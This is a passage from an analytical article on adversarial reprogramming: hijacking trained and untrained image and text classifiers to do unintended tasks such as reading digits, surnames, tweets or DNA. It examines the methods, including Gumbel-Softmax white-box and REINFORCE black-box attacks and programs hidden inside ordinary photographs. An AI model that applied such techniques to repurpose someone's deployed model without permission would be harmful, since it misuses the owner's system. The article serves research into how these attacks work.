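Normalisation stops this by dividing the input to each correction by its standard deviation. Each correction then has a variance of about 1, so the total variance grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. At the fiftieth block, the correction supplies about 2 per cent of the variance of the block's output. Before training, a deep normalised ResNet is therefore close to a network that just passes its input along.

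De and Smith checked the theory by training whole networks on CIFAR-10, with several runs at each of a range of learning rates. With batch normalisation, networks of 16, 100 and 1,000 layers reached 93.5, 94.7 and 94.6 per cent accuracy. Without it, the 16-layer network still reached 93.0 per cent, but the deeper two never improved on their starting accuracy at any learning rate. Dividing each block's output by √2 cancels the growth in variance, but the 100-layer network then reached only 88.9 per cent and the 1,000-layer one still failed. So the signal has to stay at a reasonable size, and each block's correction also has to be small compared with what the block passes straight through.

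Inactive normalisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the 2018 failures. This is still an inference, because neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report which normalisation statistics their random networks used.

### How a deep random network loses the digit

A more general theory describes what happens to two different images as they pass through many random layers. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, studied wide, fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. They found that the outcome depends largely on one number,

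χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²].

σ_w² measures the spread of the random weights, φ′ is the slope of the layer's nonlinear function, q is the variance at which the signal settles after many layers, and E is the average over a standard normal variable z. Roughly, χ says how much a layer stretches a small difference between two signals. Going backwards, each layer multiplies the squared size of the gradient by the same χ.

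If χ is below 1, the network is in what Schoenholz and colleagues call the ordered phase. Differences between images shrink until any two produce nearly the same signal, and the gradient vanishes on its way back to the input. With χ = 0.9, the squared gradient falls to about half a per cent of its size after 50 layers and to about a ten-millionth after 150. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Two nearly identical images drift apart until their signals barely reflect how similar they were, and the gradient explodes. With χ = 1.1, the squared gradient grows more than a millionfold over 150 layers. A very deep network can carry both the signal and the gradient only near χ = 1.

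The theory also gives a depth scale, the number of layers over which the similarity between two images moves most of the way to its final value. In the ordered phase this is −1/ln χ, or about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the networks learned only if their depth was at most about six times this scale, which is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9.

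In the frame attack, the digit takes up less than one per cent of the picture, so a framed 3 and a framed 8 are almost the same image. An ordered untrained network removes the small difference between them and gives every image the same answer. A chaotic one keeps the digits distinct, but a change to the frame that helps with one image need not help with the next. The measurements of Zheng and colleagues fit the second problem. On a scale where 100 per cent means that the gradients of different images never cancel when averaged, their untrained networks scored 4 to 7 per cent before the attack, compared with 13 to 29 per cent for networks trained on ImageNet.

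A small gradient can still change the program, because Elsayed and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradient. But their loss also included a penalty on large program values. When the digits contribute much less to the gradient than the penalty does, Adam's steps mostly reduce the penalty, which shrinks the program's values towards zero.

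Ordinary training can recover from a bad start because it changes the weights. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) found that in networks with batch normalisation, a single training step evens out the gradients considerably, provided they weren't too extreme to begin with. Reprogramming leaves the weights fixed, so the program has to work with the network in its initial random state.

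The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues does not apply directly to the networks in these experiments, because it doesn't cover convolutional layers or activation functions with no upper limit, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theory explains the kind of failure involved, but it can't predict the score of an untrained Inception V3.

### Switching the normalisation back on

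Englert and Lazić repair the random network as described in the previous section, by passing one batch of 50 noise images through it, storing the statistics and freezing everything. During that pass, each batch normalisation layer measures the mean and variance of each channel, stores them, and uses them to normalise the signal before passing it on. Each later layer therefore measures a signal that the earlier ones have already normalised. If a channel has a mean of 3 and a variance of 16, for instance, the layer will from then on turn a value of 7 into (7 − 3)/4 = 1.

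Anyone repeating this needs the layers to store the measured values outright. By default, a Keras batch-normalisation layer in training mode moves its stored values only one per cent of the way towards those of the current batch. A single ordinary pass would leave the stored variance at 0.99 plus a hundredth of the measured value, and getting 99 per cent of the way would take about 460 passes.

The noise images that set the victim's statistics suit the attack rather well, because the program also starts out as uniform noise. When the digit is small or faint, the victim's first inputs look almost exactly like those images. A larger or stronger digit makes the match worse, which may be one reason most of the networks did best when the digit was small or faint.

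Englert and Lazić then attacked six architectures, four of which were also in the 2018 experiment. They used both schemes from the previous section: the frame, where r is the digit's share of the width, and the blend, where v is the digit's weight. Each 2022 figure in the table is the mean MNIST test accuracy over five draws, and for some figures the accuracy varied widely between draws.

| Architecture | Untrained, 2018, frame | Untrained, 2022, frame (r ≈ 0.099) | Untrained, 2022, blend (v ≈ 0.046) | Trained, 2018, frame |
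|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 95.0 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 | 96.6 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 67.2 | 91.1 | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 88.5 | 91.8 | – |

The blended results changed the answer by showing that an image classifier can be reprogrammed to read digits without having been trained. Five of the six random networks classified about nine in ten digits correctly. They used a fixed label map and no trained output layer, so the learned input had to work through the random weights. EfficientNet-B0 reached 95.1 per cent when the digit had almost half the weight in the blend, about the same as the trained ResNets of 2018.

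It is less clear how large an advantage training still gives. Englert and Lazić compared the scores from their blending scheme with the 2018 scores for trained networks, which used a frame instead. The trained networks lead by 5.7 to 7.3 points for three of the shared architectures and by 23.3 for ResNet V2 152. But blending may well help trained networks too, and Englert and Lazić did not test it on them.

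The frame is the fairer comparison. In 2018 the digit took up 28 of 299 pixels, or 0.094 of the width, and the nearest setting in 2022 was r ≈ 0.099. At that setting, the gaps between trained and untrained networks are about 20 points for Inception V3, 18 for both ResNet V2 50 and ResNet V2 101, and 62 for ResNet V2 152. The ResNets received a digit only 22 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the original, but the next setting up gives 33 pixels and nearly the same accuracies. With the original type of program, training still seems to improve accuracy considerably, though by much less than the 52 to 85 points suggested by the 2018 results for three of these four networks.

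Some of the remaining gap is probably due to a shorter attack. Englert and Lazić trained each program for 20 passes through the data, or 1.2 million image presentations. The 2018 attacks used 20 times as many presentations on trained networks and at least four times as many on random ResNets. Englert and Lazić also kept the first optimiser and learning rate they tried. These choices may also explain why ResNet V2 50 scored 93.3 per cent in 2018 and only 77.1 per cent after the repair, although the change in its normalisation could equally be responsible.

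### Was it the repair or the blending?

Both the normalisation statistics and the way of combining digit and program changed between the 2018 scores and the best scores of 2022. Englert and Lazić report no run with the default statistics in the main text or appendices. Their claim that random networks can be reprogrammed as long as the normalisation is suitably initialised therefore lacks the comparison needed to show that the initialisation matters. A simple experiment would settle this by running the same random networks with the default and the suitably initialised statistics, using both ways of combining digit and program in each case.

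The existing results give a partial answer. The frame column holds the scheme roughly constant, and accuracy there rose from Elsayed and colleagues' 45 per cent to Englert and Lazić's 77 for Inception V3, and from 18 to 78 for ResNet V2 101. These are large improvements, achieved with a shorter attack. Differences in the random weights could still explain part of them, since Englert and Lazić used Keras defaults and Elsayed and colleagues don't describe how they initialised theirs.

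EfficientNet provides a second comparison between laboratories. Zheng and colleagues got 11.8 per cent accuracy from an untrained EfficientNet, using a frame around a digit that took up an eighth of the width. Englert and Lazić got 88.5 and 88.9 per cent at the nearest settings on either side of that size. They trained their programs on twelve times as many images and used a different optimiser, but a lack of data can hardly explain the difference, because 5,000 images were enough to bring the trained EfficientNet to 90.6 per cent. Most likely, the normalisation layers in Zheng and colleagues' untrained network weren't working.

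The blog experiment with ResNet-18 blended in a digit stretched over the whole input, but the network with random weights still reached only 44 per cent accuracy. A full-size digit is evidently not enough by itself, at least at the strength used there.

On repaired networks, however, blending clearly helps, even though it makes the digit less prominent. The squared difference between two images is proportional to r² in the frame scheme, because the digit fills that share of the area, and to v² in the blending scheme. At the settings in the table, r² is about 0.0098 and v² is about 0.0021, so blended images differ by about a fifth as much in total, yet every architecture does better with them. Blending probably helps because it spreads the difference over the whole image. These networks average their last layer of features over all positions in the image. A digit in the middle of a frame affects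 only some of those positions, while a blended digit affects all of them and overlaps the program directly.

The strength also has to be right. At v ≈ 0.001, every network was close to chance because the digit was too faint. At v ≈ 0.21, EfficientNet-B0 reached 95.0 per cent, but ResNet V2 101 had fallen from 90.9 to 59.7 per cent. Testing only one of these values could therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about random networks.

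### Harder images

Englert and Lazić repeated the whole experiment on Fashion-MNIST (ten classes of clothing and accessories) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters), which both have the same size and format as MNIST. These are the results for blending at v ≈ 0.046, again as means over five draws.

| Untrained victim | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
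| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

All these scores are far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so success with random weights isn't limited to MNIST. The frame again did worse than the other scheme on the Japanese characters, scoring 20.5 to 66.5 per cent at r ≈ 0.099. The difference between the schemes was smaller on clothing, and EfficientNet-B0 did equally well with both.

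The training gap is unknown for both datasets, because neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić reprogrammed a trained network for either one. A benefit from training might show most clearly on Japanese characters, where untrained networks' accuracy drops from about 90 to about 60 per cent. But trained networks also lose accuracy on harder tasks, as they did on CIFAR-10, so their drop could be just as large. None of these studies tested an untrained network on CIFAR-10 or any other colour images.

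### What the repair leaves unexplained

ResNet V2 152 did worst on all three datasets in the blending table, even with its normalisation working. De and Smith's theory doesn't predict this, since normalised ResNets of 1,000 layers train without difficulty. But De and Smith trained the weights, and a network that is a good starting point for training may still be hard to reprogram by changing only the input.

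There are also theoretical reasons not to expect too much of normalisation. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide, fully connected random networks without ResNet-style shortcuts, batch normalisation makes the gradient grow exponentially with depth, whatever the spread of the weights. Making the activation functions closer to linear reduces this growth but doesn't remove it. Their analysis recomputes the statistics for each batch, whereas the repair freezes them, so their result doesn't carry over exactly. Inception V3 also lacks these shortcuts and did well after the repair, so the problem can't have been severe at its depth.

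In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, AlexNet reached 20.5 per cent on MNIST with random weights and 90.1 per cent with trained ones. Faulty batch normalisation can't explain this gap, because standard AlexNet has no batch normalisation, and depth probably doesn't explain it either, because the network has only eight layers with weights. The random weights may have been too small or too large, which a run with rescaled weights could test. If that isn't the cause, AlexNet is the best evidence in these studies that training can give an image classifier something that a working normalisation layer doesn't.

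## What happens with text classifiers?

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Sequence Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) reports fifteen attacks on trained text classifiers, each repeated on an untrained copy. It is an earlier version of the paper behind the surname example. The attack worked better on the trained classifier every time, by 2.75 to 67 points. The settings were the same for both, so these differences are training gaps in the strict sense, unlike most of the image results.

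### How the program rewrites a text

As in the surname example, the program is a table of scores, θ, that turns each window of k tokens into one token from the victim's vocabulary. A token is a letter or a word, depending on the task. Dummy tokens pad short texts to the length the victim accepts, and the program shortens long ones.

The table has k × |V_T| × |V_S| entries, where |V_T| is the number of different tokens in the new task and |V_S| is the number the victim accepts. Each token of the new task has a separate list of |V_S| scores for each of the k places in the window.

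The program that makes a question classifier classify surnames has 397,650 entries, which makes it larger than the network it attacks. That network, a CNN, has about 243,000 weights, based on the layer sizes in Neekhara and colleagues' supplement. Running the program still takes little computation, because each output word requires only five lookups and some addition.

Training θ in a white-box attack requires a gradient, and drawing a word at random interrupts the chain of derivatives that leads back from the loss. The Gumbel-Softmax method gets around this by producing the blends of words described earlier. It relies on a fact about the Gumbel distribution: if you add an independent Gumbel random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and pick the word with the highest total, you pick each word with exactly its own probability. The randomness then comes from numbers that don't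 depend on θ. Picking the highest total still has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a softmax:

g_n = exp((log π_n + r_n) / temp) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + r_j) / temp).

Here π_n is the probability of word n, r_n is its Gumbel number and temp is the temperature. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and Gumbel numbers of 0.2 and 1.1. Adding each word's Gumbel number to the log of its probability gives −0.31 and 0.18, so this draw selects the less likely word. At a temperature of 2, the victim receives a blend of 44 per cent of the first word and 56 per cent of the second. At 0.2, the blend is 8 and 92 per cent, which is close to the single word the victim would receive in actual use.

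In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the victim's label, so Neekhara and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The program draws a whole sequence of words and submits it. The reward r is +1 if the label translates into the right answer and −1 if it doesn't, and the optimiser moves θ in the direction

r · Σ_i ∇ log π_i(s_i),

where s_i is the word drawn at position i. After a right answer, every word in the sequence becomes more likely in its context, including words that made no difference. This makes the signal noisy, and the method needed careful tuning. It did worse than the white-box attack in all fifteen cases. Neekhara and colleagues ran the untrained control only with the white-box attack.

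### The fifteen results

The victims originally learned to sort surnames into 18 languages, questions into six types, or film reviews into positive and negative. The new tasks were to sort surnames into five languages, questions into the same six types, and Arabic tweets into positive and negative. All figures are percentages of test examples, and the training gap compares the two white-box columns.

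| Victim | Original task | New task | Trained, black-box | Trained, white-box | Untrained, white-box | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Questions | Surnames | 80.96 | 97.03 | 44.33 | 52.70 |
| LSTM | Questions | Tweets | 73.50 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 37.50 |
| LSTM | Surnames | Questions | 68.56 | 95.23 | 28.23 | 67.00 |
| LSTM | Surnames | Tweets | 83.00 | 84.75 | 51.50 | 33.25 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | Tweets | 80.75 | 88.25 | 50.50 | 37.75 |
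| Bidirectional LSTM | Questions | Surnames | 93.51 | 99.66 | 63.14 | 36.52 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Questions | Tweets | 81.75 | 83.50 | 70.00 | 13.50 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Surnames | Questions | 94.96 | 97.15 | 80.01 | 17.14 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Surnames | Tweets | 78.75 | 84.25 | 69.25 | 15.00 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Film reviews | Tweets | 83.25 | 86.75 | 84.00 | 2.75 |
| CNN | Questions | Surnames | 88.90 | 99.22 | 93.06 | 6.16 |
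| CNN | Questions | Tweets | 82.25 | 87.25 | 76.25 | 11.00 |
| CNN | Surnames | Questions | 71.03 | 97.61 | 33.45 | 64.16 |
| CNN | Surnames | Tweets | 80.75 | 86.50 | 60.00 | 26.50 |
| CNN | Film reviews | Tweets | 84.00 | 87.00 | 84.25 | 2.75 |

The mean gap is about 46 points for the LSTMs, 22 for the CNNs and 17 for the bidirectional LSTMs, which combine one LSTM reading forwards with another reading backwards. The gaps for the CNNs range from 2.75 to 64.16 points.

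Most of this variation comes from the untrained victims. In the nine attacks that used tweets, the trained victims all scored between 83.50 and 88.25 per cent, close to the 87.25 to 88.75 per cent that the same architectures reached when Neekhara and colleagues trained them directly on the tweets. The three victims trained on film reviews did only slightly better than the three trained on surnames, even though judging film reviews is more like judging tweets. They averaged 87.3 per cent and 85.2 per cent respectively, a difference of about nine tweets in a test set of 400.

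### What an untrained victim takes from its "original task"

An untrained victim network has no original task, so calling it a film review classifier only means that it has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two output labels and the same maximum input length as the film review network. The tweet results show how much these settings might matter.

| Copied from | Vocabulary | Labels | Entries in θ | Untrained LSTM | Untrained bidirectional LSTM | Untrained CNN |
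|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname classifier | 90 | 18 | 429,750 | 51.50 | 69.25 | 60.00 |
| Question classifier | 1,205 | 6 | 5,753,875 | 50.00 | 70.00 | 76.25 |
| Film review classifier | 10,000 | 2 | 47,750,000 | 50.50 | 84.00 | 84.25 |

The CNN's accuracy rises from 60 to 76 to 84 per cent as the vocabulary grows, although none of the three networks has been trained. The program itself probably learns much of the task. It resembles the hidden layer of a small neural network, with one unit for each word the victim accepts, and the random victim serves as a fixed output layer. With more words available, the optimiser is more likely to find some that happen to push the random scores towards the correct class. For the largest vocabulary, θ has more than forty times as many entries as the CNN has weights, and it is fitted to only 1,600 training tweets.

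This is an inference from single runs, and there are other explanations. The number of labels falls from 18 to 2 as the vocabulary grows. With 18 labels, the program has to make one of the two labels in use score higher than sixteen unused ones for every tweet, a requirement that disappears when there are only two labels. The bidirectional LSTM fits this explanation at least as well, since it gained less than a point when the vocabulary grew thirteenfold, then 14 points when the unused labels disappeared. The maximum input length may also have differed, and some of the random networks may have been easier to reprogram by chance. The optimiser settings can't be responsible, since they were identical for all three tweet attacks on each architecture.

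It is also unclear how many words the program could use. Neekhara and colleagues say they limited it to the 1,000 most frequent words in the black-box attacks when the victim's vocabulary was very large. If they did the same in the white-box attacks, the program had about as many words available for the question victims as for the film review victims, and vocabulary size can't explain the CNN's last eight points.

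Even without that limit, the advantage of a larger vocabulary should be fairly modest. If each word's effect on the right label were a random draw from a bell curve, the best of 90 words would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Program size also can't explain the differences between architectures, because all three untrained victims had programs with 542,250 entries on the question task, yet they scored 28, 80 and 33 per cent.

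Separating these explanations would take little work, because an untrained victim can have any combination of vocabulary size and number of labels. Testing one random CNN with 10,000 words and 18 labels, and another with 90 words and two labels, would show which factor matters more. Repeating each test with several random initializations would show how much the results vary by chance.

### How much of the classifying happens in the program?

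Neekhara and colleagues compared context widths for all three architectures on surnames and tweets. Simple substitution (k = 1) did much worse than wider contexts, so they chose k = 5 as a reasonable compromise between accuracy and computation.

Neekhara and colleagues took this as evidence that simple substitution is too limited. But a k = 1 program can preserve all the information in a surname, like a substitution cipher, as long as it turns different letters into different words. A victim that could combine the letters by itself would not need a wider window. Since the wider window helped a lot, the program must do some of the combining. Too few parameters is a less likely reason for the failure at k = 1, because θ would still have 79,530 entries for surnames on the question classifier, or 22 for every training name. Running the same experiment on untrained victims would measure the program's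 share more directly, but they don't report doing so.

The programs' output suggests how the program and the victim divide the work. Just as "Murphy" became a string containing "world" and "city", surnames that had to be classified as "human" became strings containing "Who". The string for the Portuguese name "Ferreiro" contained it twice. The program's mistakes follow the same pattern. It turned the Polish name "Maly" into a string containing "world" and "home", so the victim classified it as "location", which stands for "Scottish". The program apparently recognises groups of letters and writes a keyword for each, and the victim weighs the keywords. This uses associations the victim learned in training, but not in a very demanding way.

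The one-layer CNN used as a baseline, which involves no victim network, scored 71.51 per cent on surnames, 83.77 on questions and 74.75 on tweets. All fifteen attacks on trained victims beat it by at least 8 points. Only four of the fifteen attacks on untrained victims did: the CNN on surnames, the CNNs with question and film review vocabularies on tweets, and the bidirectional LSTM with the film review vocabulary on tweets. This is probably the study's best evidence that the trained victims contribute substantially, although the one-layer CNN had a trained output and the attacks didn't.

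The surname scores may be less informative than they look, because the test names were probably also in the training data. The names come from Robertson's (2017) programming tutorial *NLP From Scratch*, which has 20,074 of them, but Neekhara and colleagues report 143,786 examples for the 18-language version, about seven times as many. For the five-language version, the counts in mathspp's *your first recurrent neural network*, which uses the same collection, add up to 704 names, but the study has 4,541 examples. In both cases the ratio is close to the average name length (7.1 letters for the 18 languages and 6.5 for the five), as if someone had accidentally entered each name once per letter.

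That is a guess, but some kind of repetition seems likely. If a name appears six times and a random four fifths of the data goes into the training set, a name in the test set almost certainly appears in the training set too. The untrained CNN's 93.06 per cent would then mostly be evidence that a program with 397,650 entries can memorise about 700 names through a random network. The trained victims' scores near 99 per cent would have the same problem. The tweet and question results are more reliable because they don't depend on the surname test set.

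### Why do untrained LSTMs do so badly?

On tweets, the three untrained LSTMs got 206, 200 and 202 of 400 right. Half the tweets in the collection are positive and half negative, so this is no better than guessing. On surnames, the untrained LSTM scored 44.33 per cent, probably by giving nearly the same answer for every name. By mathspp's counts, 297 of the 704 names are Dutch, so always answering "Dutch" would score about 42 per cent, although the exact share in the study would depend on how the names were repeated.

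As the surname example suggested, the cause is probably poor memory. An LSTM keeps information in a cell state c, which it updates at each step t:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · (new content).

The forget gate f_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much to add. In a new network with small random weights and no bias, f_t is near 0.5, so each step roughly halves what earlier steps stored. After ten steps, about a thousandth is left. The victim's prediction comes from the last step, and the text is followed by padding tokens that are nearly the same for every tweet. Unless the network skips these tokens, the LSTM's final state mostly reflects the padding.

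Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, ran an experiment with the same structure. They gave recurrent networks a handwritten digit in the first step, followed by steps of pure noise, and trained them to identify the digit at the end. They calculated how many steps a signal should last from the spread of the initial random weights, much as Schoenholz and colleagues had done for layers. The prediction matched the results well, and training failed once the sequence was several times longer than the calculated number of steps. Most of these tests used networks with separate weights for each step, unlike ordinary LSTMs, and the match was less close when the weights were shared. These networks failed even though training could change their weights. A reprogrammed network's weights are fixed, so it should have even more trouble.

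Poor memory would also explain why the other two architectures did better. The backward half of a bidirectional LSTM reads the padding first and the text last, and the classifier uses its output at the first position, just after it has read the whole text. The CNN keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the text, and has no running state to lose.

Random LSTMs can be quite useful when a classifier is trained on their output. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) passed sentences through random bidirectional LSTMs, took the average or maximum of the states across all steps, and trained only a linear classifier. They tested this on the same kind of question classification that Neekhara and colleagues used. With word vectors trained on a large body of text, the random LSTM reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.8 for a trained encoder. When the word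 vectors were random too, as in the untrained victims, it still reached 79.8 per cent. The untrained LSTM victim, which used only the final state and a fixed label map, scored 28.23 on its version of the task.

Wieting and Kiela also found that the choice of random weights matters. With random word vectors, four of their six initialisation schemes gave 78 to 80 per cent accuracy on questions, but the other two gave only 53.8 and 61.4. The random LSTM contributed little. Multiplying each word vector by a random matrix and pooling the results, without any LSTM, reached 88.8 per cent with trained word vectors and 83.0 with random ones. So most of the accuracy came from which words were in the question, and a random LSTM mainly has to preserve that information.

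Adding a bias to the forget gate is a simple way to make an untrained LSTM lose less of its signal. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) found that a bias of 1 was enough to bring trained LSTMs level with a competing design, the GRU. In the simplified calculation above, a bias of 1 raises the gate from 0.5 to about 0.73, which leaves 4 per cent of the signal after ten steps instead of 0.1. A bias of 3 would leave about three fifths. Neekhara and colleagues don't list this bias among their settings. Trying a few values on the untrained LSTMs would be the text equivalent of switching on batch normalisation in the image networks. If accuracy rose well above chance, much of the 46-point gap would come from the trained LSTM's ability to retain information, which it could have learned from almost any text.

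### Do learned representations matter?

Neekhara and colleagues concluded that the representations a classifier learns on its original task are important for reprogramming it. They added that badly scaled random weights might instead have made the optimisation harder, as Elsayed and colleagues had suggested for images.

The results show that training helps. The trained victim did better in all fifteen comparisons, although in two of them the margin was only 2.75 points, or eleven tweets, which may be within the noise. It is much less clear that training helps because the victim learns representations of language. If it did, the choice of original task should matter more than it did on tweets. The largest gap for a CNN, 64.16 points on questions, is also hard to blame on missing knowledge of language, because an untrained bidirectional LSTM reached 80 per cent on the same task with the same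 vocabulary, labels and optimiser settings. An unlucky draw of random weights, or bad scaling of them, would explain the untrained CNN's failure at least as well.

Access to gradients could matter more than the victim's training. In three of the fifteen cases, the white-box attack on an untrained victim beat the black-box attack on the trained one. The CNN on surnames scored 93.06 per cent untrained against 88.90 trained, and the margins for the two film review victims were one and three tweets. In those cases, an attacker who could only query a trained service would have done about as well with a random network on their own computer. They would have done better by training an ordinary CNN on the new task, which reached 99.77 per cent on the surnames and 88.00 on the tweets.

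## What happens when an image classifier is made to read text or DNA?

Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers to sort reviews, news stories and DNA sequences, and repeated the attacks on untrained copies. An untrained vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, did about as well as the trained one on all four text tasks. However, the program and a linear layer together solve those tasks about as well without the transformer. On DNA, where the order of the letters matters, the trained transformer beat the untrained one by 41 points on one task and 6 on the other.

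### How a text becomes a picture

The program is a table of small coloured squares, one for each token. A token is a word in the text tasks and a single letter (A, C, G or T) in the DNA tasks. To classify a text, the program looks up each token's square and lays the squares side by side, row by row, in a 384 by 384 pixel image. If p is the width of a square and n = 384/p is the number that fit in a row, token number k (counting from 0) has its top left corner at

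row p · ⌊k/n⌋, column p · (k mod n),

and its pixel values are tanh(θ[t_k]), where θ is the learned table and t_k is the token.

Squares 16 pixels wide leave room for 576 tokens, 32 pixels for 144 and 48 pixels for 64. Larger squares did better in early tests, so Neekhara and colleagues set the width in each task to the largest multiple of 16 pixels that would fit the longest sequence. A padding token fills any space left over.

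Each square has 3p² adjustable numbers, or 768 at the smallest size and 6,912 at the largest. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would therefore need at least 7.7 million adjustable numbers. The two DNA programs are much smaller because they cover only four letters. They have about 28,000 and 3,000 numbers, excluding the padding square.

A token's square is the same wherever the token appears and whatever surrounds it. In the terms of the earlier text attack, the context width is 1. The program conveys the order of the tokens through the positions of their squares, but it can't respond to that order. Only the victim can use word order or letter order, so this is a much cleaner test than the surname experiment.

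The score for each new class is the highest score among its ten ImageNet classes, which Neekhara and colleagues chose from the victim's response to a blank image. In an untrained convolutional network, that choice is close to random, because with the usual starting values an all-zero image stays zero until the last layer. The final scores are then that layer's biases, which start out random or all equal.

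This probably doesn't handicap the untrained network much, since its outputs are interchangeable. The loss also compares only the scores of the new classes, so the program doesn't have to suppress hundreds of unused labels.

### Results for four architectures

Yelp and IMDB are collections of positive and negative reviews. AG News has four topics, and DBPedia has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. The Splice task concerns introns, the stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out before making a protein. Given 60 letters, the classifier predicts whether an intron begins at the centre, ends there, or does neither. For H3, it predicts whether a 500-letter sequence wraps around a particular protein.

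Hussain's 2023 dissertation, *Robust and Efficient Deep Learning for Multimedia Generation and Recognition*, reprints the paper and gives the full results. Each cell shows the percentage of test examples classified correctly with the trained victim, then with the untrained one.

| Task | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 92.82 / 92.73 | 93.29 / 68.50 | 89.19 / 65.56 | 93.47 / 52.97 |
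| IMDB | 86.76 / 88.38 | 85.60 / 81.08 | 80.67 / 52.87 | 87.26 / 50.26 |
| AG News | 91.59 / 91.45 | 89.88 / 82.37 | 89.78 / 50.43 | 90.46 / 24.87 |
| DBPedia | 97.62 / 97.56 | 96.31 / 30.12 | 95.70 / 52.87 | 96.77 / 19.61 |
| Splice | 95.31 / 54.13 | 94.48 / 48.57 | 95.10 / 91.22 | 92.04 / 50.20 |
| H3 | 82.57 / 77.02 | 78.16 / 73.00 | 80.29 / 64.20 | 80.16 / 51.17 |

For the three convolutional networks, the trained version outscored the untrained one in all 18 comparisons, by 3.88 to 77.16 points. The transformer's two versions scored within 0.14 points of each other on three of the text tasks, and on IMDB the untrained version scored 1.62 points higher, the best IMDB result of any victim. The researchers' statement that the transformer did best on five of the six tasks holds only if this result is counted, because the trained EfficientNet beat the trained transformer on both sets of reviews.

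The attack used the same learning rate and limit of 100,000 steps for every victim, so the gaps reflect the victims' training. However, each cell is a single figure, with no repeats on other draws. The untrained Inception V3 has 52.87 per cent on both IMDB and DBPedia, even though they have different test sets and numbers of classes. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so neither figure is very reliable.

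### How far word counts go

Neekhara and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same tasks. The simplest used TF-IDF, which counts how often each token occurs, gives rarer tokens more weight, and ignores order. Another version also counted runs of up to three tokens. The last column of the table gives the results for the better of two small neural networks they trained from scratch.

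| Task | Program-only control | Single-token counts | Counts of short runs | Best network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.86 | 92.50 | 92.93 | 95.94 |
| IMDB | 87.75 | 88.52 | 88.43 | 90.02 |
| AG News | 91.39 | 90.92 | 90.69 | 92.09 |
| DBPedia | 97.01 | 97.12 | 97.16 | 98.09 |
| Splice | 50.41 | 51.42 | 72.24 | 93.26 |
| H3 | 75.12 | 75.68 | 78.89 | 86.84 |

The program-only control, which comes from the paper's supplement, closely tracks the single-token counts. The mathematics explains why. The control's linear layer receives only the average of a text's N squares, so if token t occurs n_t times, the score for class c is

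w_c · Σ_t (n_t/N) θ[t] + b_c = Σ_t (n_t/N) (w_c · θ[t]) + b_c.

Each token contributes one number per class, multiplied by its frequency. The control is therefore a word counter, whatever the squares look like.

On the text tasks, the program-only control, which is in effect a word counter, outscored 11 of the 16 attacks on trained victims, including all four on IMDB. The largest lead any attack had over the control was 3.61 points, for EfficientNet on Yelp. The control's advantage may be partly due to its trained output layer, which the attacks lacked. Still, an attacker who wanted to sort reviews would gain little or nothing by using the trained network. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that the control's success on text made an existing model seem less necessary.

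The near-zero gaps for the transformer are thus poor evidence about what training contributes. If the program can do the whole task, any victim that passes on the program's output will score about the same, so T, U and the floor F will be close together even if the trained network has learned a lot that would help with a harder task. A small gap is evidence about training only when T is well above F.

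That condition holds on Splice, where the four trained victims beat the program-only control by 42 to 45 points, and to a lesser extent on H3, where they beat it by 3 to 7. These victims had learned only from photographs, so the training must have given them something quite general.

Neekhara and colleagues also hid the program inside an ordinary photograph, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. All four trained victim networks then fell below the program-only control on every text task, but they lost no more than half a point on Splice. They lost 5 to 6 points on H3, so a large contribution from the victim may not fully explain why scores on Splice barely dropped. Neekhara and colleagues did not test untrained networks with a hidden program.

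### Why the untrained transformer resembles a word counter

The untrained transformer beat the program-only control on all six tasks, but by at most 3.72 points, so it may be doing almost the same calculation as the control.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. Its attention layers update each vector with a weighted average of the others. The program's squares are multiples of 16 pixels wide, so every patch belongs to a single token. The transformer therefore receives the tokens separately, much as a language model does.

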